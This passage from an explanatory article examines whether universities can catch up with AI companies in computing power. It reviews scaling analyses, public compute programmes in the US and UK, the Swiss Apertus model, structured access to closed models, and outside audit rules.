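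The theory also assumes that every model is learning to predict the same body of human text. Companies increasingly train models on data generated by other models and by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from the results. Models trained in these ways can acquire skills that are rare or absent in human writing, so there may be no common limit for the model with less compute to approach. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result holds in such cases.

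### The choice of measure

Even where the theory holds, the gap in loss may shrink while the gap in something people care about more grows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) addresses this problem. Its co-authors include Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, and it considerably narrows their earlier conclusion.

Its main result depends on whether a measure has an upper limit. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so if both models keep improving with compute, they approach the same limit and the gap must eventually close. On a measure without a limit, the gap ordinarily closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises by only about 7% when compute increases a millionfold from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Most unbounded measures of interest grow faster than that, so the frontier model keeps or extends its lead on them.

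Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI to write code. The first checks the work at regular intervals, for example after every few hours' worth of human effort, and wants as much of it as possible to be correct. Because success can't go above 100%, this engineer will eventually see little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The second wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable risk of failure. Task length has no maximum, so this engineer keeps benefiting from the larger model.

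Both engineers could be using the same two models. Suppose that a task consists of separate steps, all of which must succeed, and that the cheap model fails at 2% of steps and the frontier model at 1%. Suppose that some years later both error rates have fallen tenfold. These numbers are invented, but the formula behind them is the one in the paper:

| | Cheap model | Frontier model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
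| Success on a 10-step task, at first | 82% | 90% | 9 points |
| Success on a 10-step task, later | 98% | 99% | 1 point |
| Steps completed half the time, at first | 34 | 69 | 35 steps |
| Steps completed half the time, later | 346 | 693 | 347 steps |

The gap in success nearly disappears while the gap in task length grows tenfold. Fogelson and colleagues find the same pattern when they apply their model to task lengths estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They describe those results as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

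The bounded measure is sometimes the right one, as in chess. Programs can keep getting stronger against each other, but any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat human players gains nothing from a bigger computer.

The right measure for academic research depends on the question. A small model may be enough to study how models represent grammar or why they give biased answers, as long as it shows the behaviour. But research on what AI agents do over days of unsupervised work needs a model that can work for that long, and a university that relies on its own training runs could remain behind indefinitely on such questions.

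Competition creates another kind of lasting advantage, because when a reward goes only to whoever is best, a tiny lead is enough to win it. Fogelson and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover these cases. State-of-the-art status is one such reward, and winning it is the most realistic way for a new university model to enter Epoch AI's list. Academia could therefore stay almost absent from counts of notable models even if its models became nearly as good as industry's.

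Catching up also takes time, and it depends on companies' discoveries reaching everyone else. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues use, a laboratory with a fixed budget would need about five years to match a training run with 1,000 times its present compute. Most of that progress comes from better algorithms. If companies kept every improvement secret and universities found none, closing the same gap through cheaper hardware alone would take about 20 years. The real figure should lie between the two, because academics also invent algorithms and companies' methods leak or get published.

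Researchers who can work with a downloaded model wait much less. Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper open-weight models have often matched the capabilities of expensive closed ones in under a year. The long delay applies to experiments that require training a model from scratch, for instance without suspect data. By the time a university could afford to retrain a model of today's size, the public would have been using the original for years.

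## What did the authors recommend, and what has been done?

Besiroglu and colleagues recommended that governments provide computing for researchers and that open science projects share more trained models. For models that companies keep private, they proposed structured access, which allows controlled use under technical and legal limits, and third-party audits, in which an independent body checks a developer's claims.

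They did not ask for computing without conditions. A national facility can buy and maintain hardware more cheaply than many separate universities can, but Besiroglu and colleagues noted that governments were setting up such facilities partly to compete with other countries and train talent. They wanted the computing to go to research that industry is likely to neglect:

- testing large models and working out how they function
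- making models safer, more secure and more robust
- building open models for needs that bring in little money, such as neglected tropical diseases, climate change, public health and languages with few digital resources
- exploratory research that will probably fail but could matter a lot if it succeeds, especially work that draws on other academic fields.

Sharing models serves the same purposes, because a team that starts from someone else's model avoids most of the cost of training. Structured access would let independent researchers, including social scientists and ethicists, look for flaws without making the company give up its intellectual property. Audits were a fallback in case academics could not provide enough scrutiny.

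### Public compute in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, the month the paper came out. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds research, led it with 14 other agencies and 28 private partners, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). Researchers apply for time on existing government-funded supercomputers, or for credits and services that companies donate. In its first 18 months, the pilot served more than 400 research teams and educators. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the number was about 900, across all 50 states, after two and a half years.

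The pilot had little computing to share. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the pilot's six government-funded computing sites had a combined peak speed of 3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, roughly that of 5,000 H100s. One supercomputer, Summit, provided 87.5% of this and was due to close that October. The other five sites together equalled only about 600 H100s, although the pilot later added more systems.

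Most of the machines were also used for other science. CSET calculated that the time set aside for AI projects could provide at most 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with every chip running at full speed. That was enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4, and many projects had to share it.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. In September 2026 NSF established an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, to turn the pilot into a permanent service. Bruch, writing for the San Diego centre, gives the award as $35 million over five years, the maximum NSF had offered. NSF will review the operations centre's performance after two years and can renew the award for another five.

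The $35 million pays for a single web portal, user support, training and coordination, at about $7 million a year. NSF ruled out using it to acquire or run the hardware that research projects depend on, so NAIRR's capacity still depends on other government budgets and on company donations. For the pilot, NSF lists $24 million worth of computing from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft.

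NAIRR's stated goals come fairly close to the authors' priorities. One of the four is to advance "AI interpretability, security and trust". The others are faster discovery, a larger AI workforce and greater use of public and private resources. A biologist who uses AI to study proteins counts towards NAIRR's success as much as a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a language model. The number of teams served does not show how much computing went to each goal. Bruch describes the new centre as aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

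### Public compute in the United Kingdom

The UK spent £250 million on the first stage of its AI Research Resource (AIRR), which paid for two new supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and Dawn has 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to the government page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, updated in June 2026. The government has promised another £1 billion to expand the programme at least twentyfold by 2030.

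In November 2026 the government published an evaluation of the first stage by the consultancy London Economics. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The evaluators called the speed of the set-up "remarkable", and most users surveyed said that the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. About two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services. However, users have an incentive to praise computing they receive for free, and new products are a poor measure of whether anyone has scrutinised a model.

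The machines could meet demand during the period studied, but the evaluators saw signs that capacity was beginning to limit use. One reason was that Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, had started giving start-ups time on the machines. Academics may therefore have to compete with companies for computing power that was meant to offset companies' advantage.

In a second government-commissioned report, the consultancy Technopolis predicts that demand will rise from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand for advanced computing. These figures are inconsistent, because 15% of 33 billion hours is about 5 billion, while Isambard-AI could supply at most 48 million GPU-hours a year, roughly a hundredth as much. At least one of the estimates must measure something else, so the forecast is a weak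 guide to how much computing the UK needs.

The UK's rules for applicants favour economic growth more than scrutiny of AI. AIRR's Rapid Access route is for small and medium-sized organisations developing AI products. The Gateway route gives first-time users up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. The Innovator route, which closed to applications in January 2026, offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months. A separate call reposted by Startup Networks offered up to a million GPU-hours for AI in science, with priorities such as nuclear fusion, medical research and quantum technologies. A team studying the failures of language models could apply through the general routes, but none of them reserves time for such work.

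These allocations are easier to judge as numbers of chips running without a break:

- Gateway: 10,000 hours over three months ≈ 5 chips
- Innovator: 150,000 hours over six months ≈ 34 chips
- AI for science: 1,000,000 hours over six months ≈ 230 chips

The entry-level award therefore provides close to the four GPUs that a typical academic in the 2024 survey could already use, though Isambard-AI's chips are probably faster than most of theirs. The larger awards make a bigger difference, since few university groups could afford to run 34 modern chips for half a year on their own.

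### Who gets the time

A national system can narrow the gap between industry and academia while giving most universities little additional computing. In *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage*, White, DeLeon and colleagues (2024) studied the NSF-funded supercomputers that American researchers shared through the ACCESS programme and its predecessor. From 2014 to 2023, universities in the top category for research activity had 70.8% of the users and used 77.3% of the computing. Universities in the next category had 8.3% of the users and used 5.8% of the computing.

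These data cover all sciences and predate NAIRR. They do not by themselves show unfair treatment, because leading research universities employ a large share of the people who need a supercomputer. But users at these universities also consumed more computing per person than users elsewhere. From September 2022 to December 2023, about 10% of users consumed about 90% of the computing.

White and colleagues also describe science gateways, which are websites that run specialised calculations for researchers who don't know how to operate a supercomputer. Over the same 16 months, the gateways served about 35,000 users, three times as many as submitted jobs directly, while using only 3% of the computing. Biology accounted for 93% of the gateways' jobs, with thousands of researchers using the same few tools. A similar website could let researchers run standard tests on open-weight AI models, but it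 would not help someone who needs to design a new experiment.

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* asks whether the permanent NAIRR will reach universities with fewer resources. Applying for computing and grants takes staff and time, which richer institutions have more of. Among leading American research universities, the article finds median computing research spending of $6.1 million in states that historically receive little NSF funding and $14.9 million in other states. NSF's current award supporting ACCESS is also due to end in 2027, just as the new operations centre is getting started. A national system that mainly serves the top universities would do little to narrow the gap that Ahmed and Wahed found between large firms and non-elite universities.

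### Training models on public machines

Public computing can support open science by producing models that others can study and adapt. Besiroglu and colleagues cited BigScience, an open research project that ran in 2021 and 2022 with support from GENCI, a French public computing organisation. A more recent example is Apertus, a model that two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. They published its parameters, training code and methods for reconstructing its training data. Apertus also includes many languages that commercial models cover poorly, such as Romansh, which fits the authors' request for work on neglected needs.

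The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training compute, this comes to

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Grok-3, which xAI had released seven months earlier, took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so Apertus used at most about 6% as much. Apertus was still a very large project by academic standards, using about twice CSET's figure for all the compute the NAIRR pilot had set aside for AI in 2024. The UK's million-hour award would cover less than a quarter of the compute Apertus used, assuming chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s running at 40% utilisation.

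The Swiss team could do this because the national centre has a large machine, Alps, which State of AI's *Compute Index* lists as having 10,752 GH200 chips. Few countries have a public system of that size, and companies' data centres are much bigger. The table compares public systems with a leading company site of the same year, using Epoch AI's estimates for the companies. It counts each GPU in the British and German machines as one H100, which is an approximation.

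| Year | Public system | H100-equivalents | Company data centre | H100-equivalents | Public system's size relative to company's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | NAIRR pilot, six sites | 5,000 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 5% |
| 2026 | Isambard-AI and Dawn, UK | 6,500 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 0.9% |
| 2026 | JUPITER, Germany | 23,500 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 3% |

The UK's planned expansion would not close the gap. Twenty times the capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn is about 130,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of what Meta had at one site in May 2026. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a twentyfold increase takes two and a half years, while the UK has allowed five. If public compute is meant to let universities train models as large as industry's, it is failing and will probably continue to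 fail.

### How much compute scrutiny needs

The authors' priorities do not all require matching industry, because testing a finished model takes far less compute than training it. Running a model costs about two operations per parameter for each token, against six in training, and a test uses far fewer tokens. Suppose that researchers want a million answers of 1,000 tokens each from a model the size of Apertus:

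- testing: 2 × 70 billion × 1 billion tokens = 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- training: 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 45,000 times as much

Even if the chips ran at 10% of their peak speed, the test would take about 400 GPU-hours. The UK's smallest award would cover 25 such tests. For this kind of research, a public system with 1% of a company's capacity can be very useful, and a steady supply of small awards may do more good than one large training run.

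This answer to the objection has limits. Experiments on training itself still need training runs, and academics who do them on small models can't be sure that the results carry over to large ones. Studies of AI agents that work for days also use many more tokens than a set of short questions. Finally, the calculation assumes that the researchers have the model, and more GPUs will not help them study the internals of one that its developer refuses to share.

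Some reforms would cost governments almost nothing. *Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem* proposes that conferences, funders and developers adopt new norms, including separate benchmark tracks for work with little compute, required comparisons with lightweight methods, and standard reporting of compute and energy use. The paper argues that neither cheaper hardware nor occasional cloud credits will solve the problem on their own.

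The case for standard reporting is the clearest, since so few of the papers that Hao and colleagues studied gave the number of GPUs used. Requiring lightweight baselines would also show when an expensive method succeeds mainly because of its hardware. Separate tracks are riskier. They could win recognition for efficient work, but reviewers could also come to see them as a lesser category for people who can't afford to compete in the main one.

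### Access to closed models

Besiroglu and colleagues pointed to early structured access programmes for GPT-3 and Meta's largest OPT model, open to researchers in universities, government and civil society. They wanted standard rules to replace each company's separate arrangements, and thought NAIRR might be well placed to write them for the United States.

NAIRR has arranged access separately with each company. NSF's list of pilot contributions includes up to $1 million in OpenAI credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society, which is close to what the authors had in mind. Anthropic offered ten climate change researchers access to its Claude model, which helps them use the model but has little to do with scrutinising it. NSF's announced tasks for the new operations centre include coordinating the companies and running the portal, but not writing a common standard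 for access to closed models.

The authors left open four questions about how to design such a standard, which these programmes only partly resolve. One was how to limit what researchers can do with a model without making thorough research impossible. Credits avoid this question because they give researchers only the kind of access that customers have. Another was how to avoid favouring institutions that are already well connected. OpenAI set aside up to $250,000 in model access and accounts for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions, but for applied research and coursework rather than safety research.

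The remaining questions were who should watch for misuse and how programmes should keep up as models change. Each company still largely decides both for itself. This is convenient for the companies, which know their systems best, but it lets them control research that may embarrass them.

Researchers also lack firm legal protection. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for people who bypass a generative model's safeguards to study bias and other harms. It found that the main obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms, which a copyright exemption would not change. A researcher whose tests break the terms of use can still lose the account needed to finish the study.

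### Outside audits

On audits, the authors asked only for a task force to study how to carry out and pay for third-party audits, which uses of AI to audit first, and how to protect trade secrets. They also hoped audits would give academics a way to contribute their expertise without joining the companies that build the models.

Governments have since introduced rules that address outside evaluation of AI models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate models that pose the most serious risks. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after looking for one. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is weaker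 on this point. It requires the largest developers to disclose how much third parties were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but does not require them to involve any.

Both sets of rules focus on severe risks, such as help with making weapons. They may not cover many of the problems that academics study, including bias and poor performance in less common languages. The European code also lets the developer appoint the evaluator, and an evaluator that depends on developers for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Who pays for an audit therefore affects whether its findings can be trusted, and the authors wanted the task force to study who should pay.
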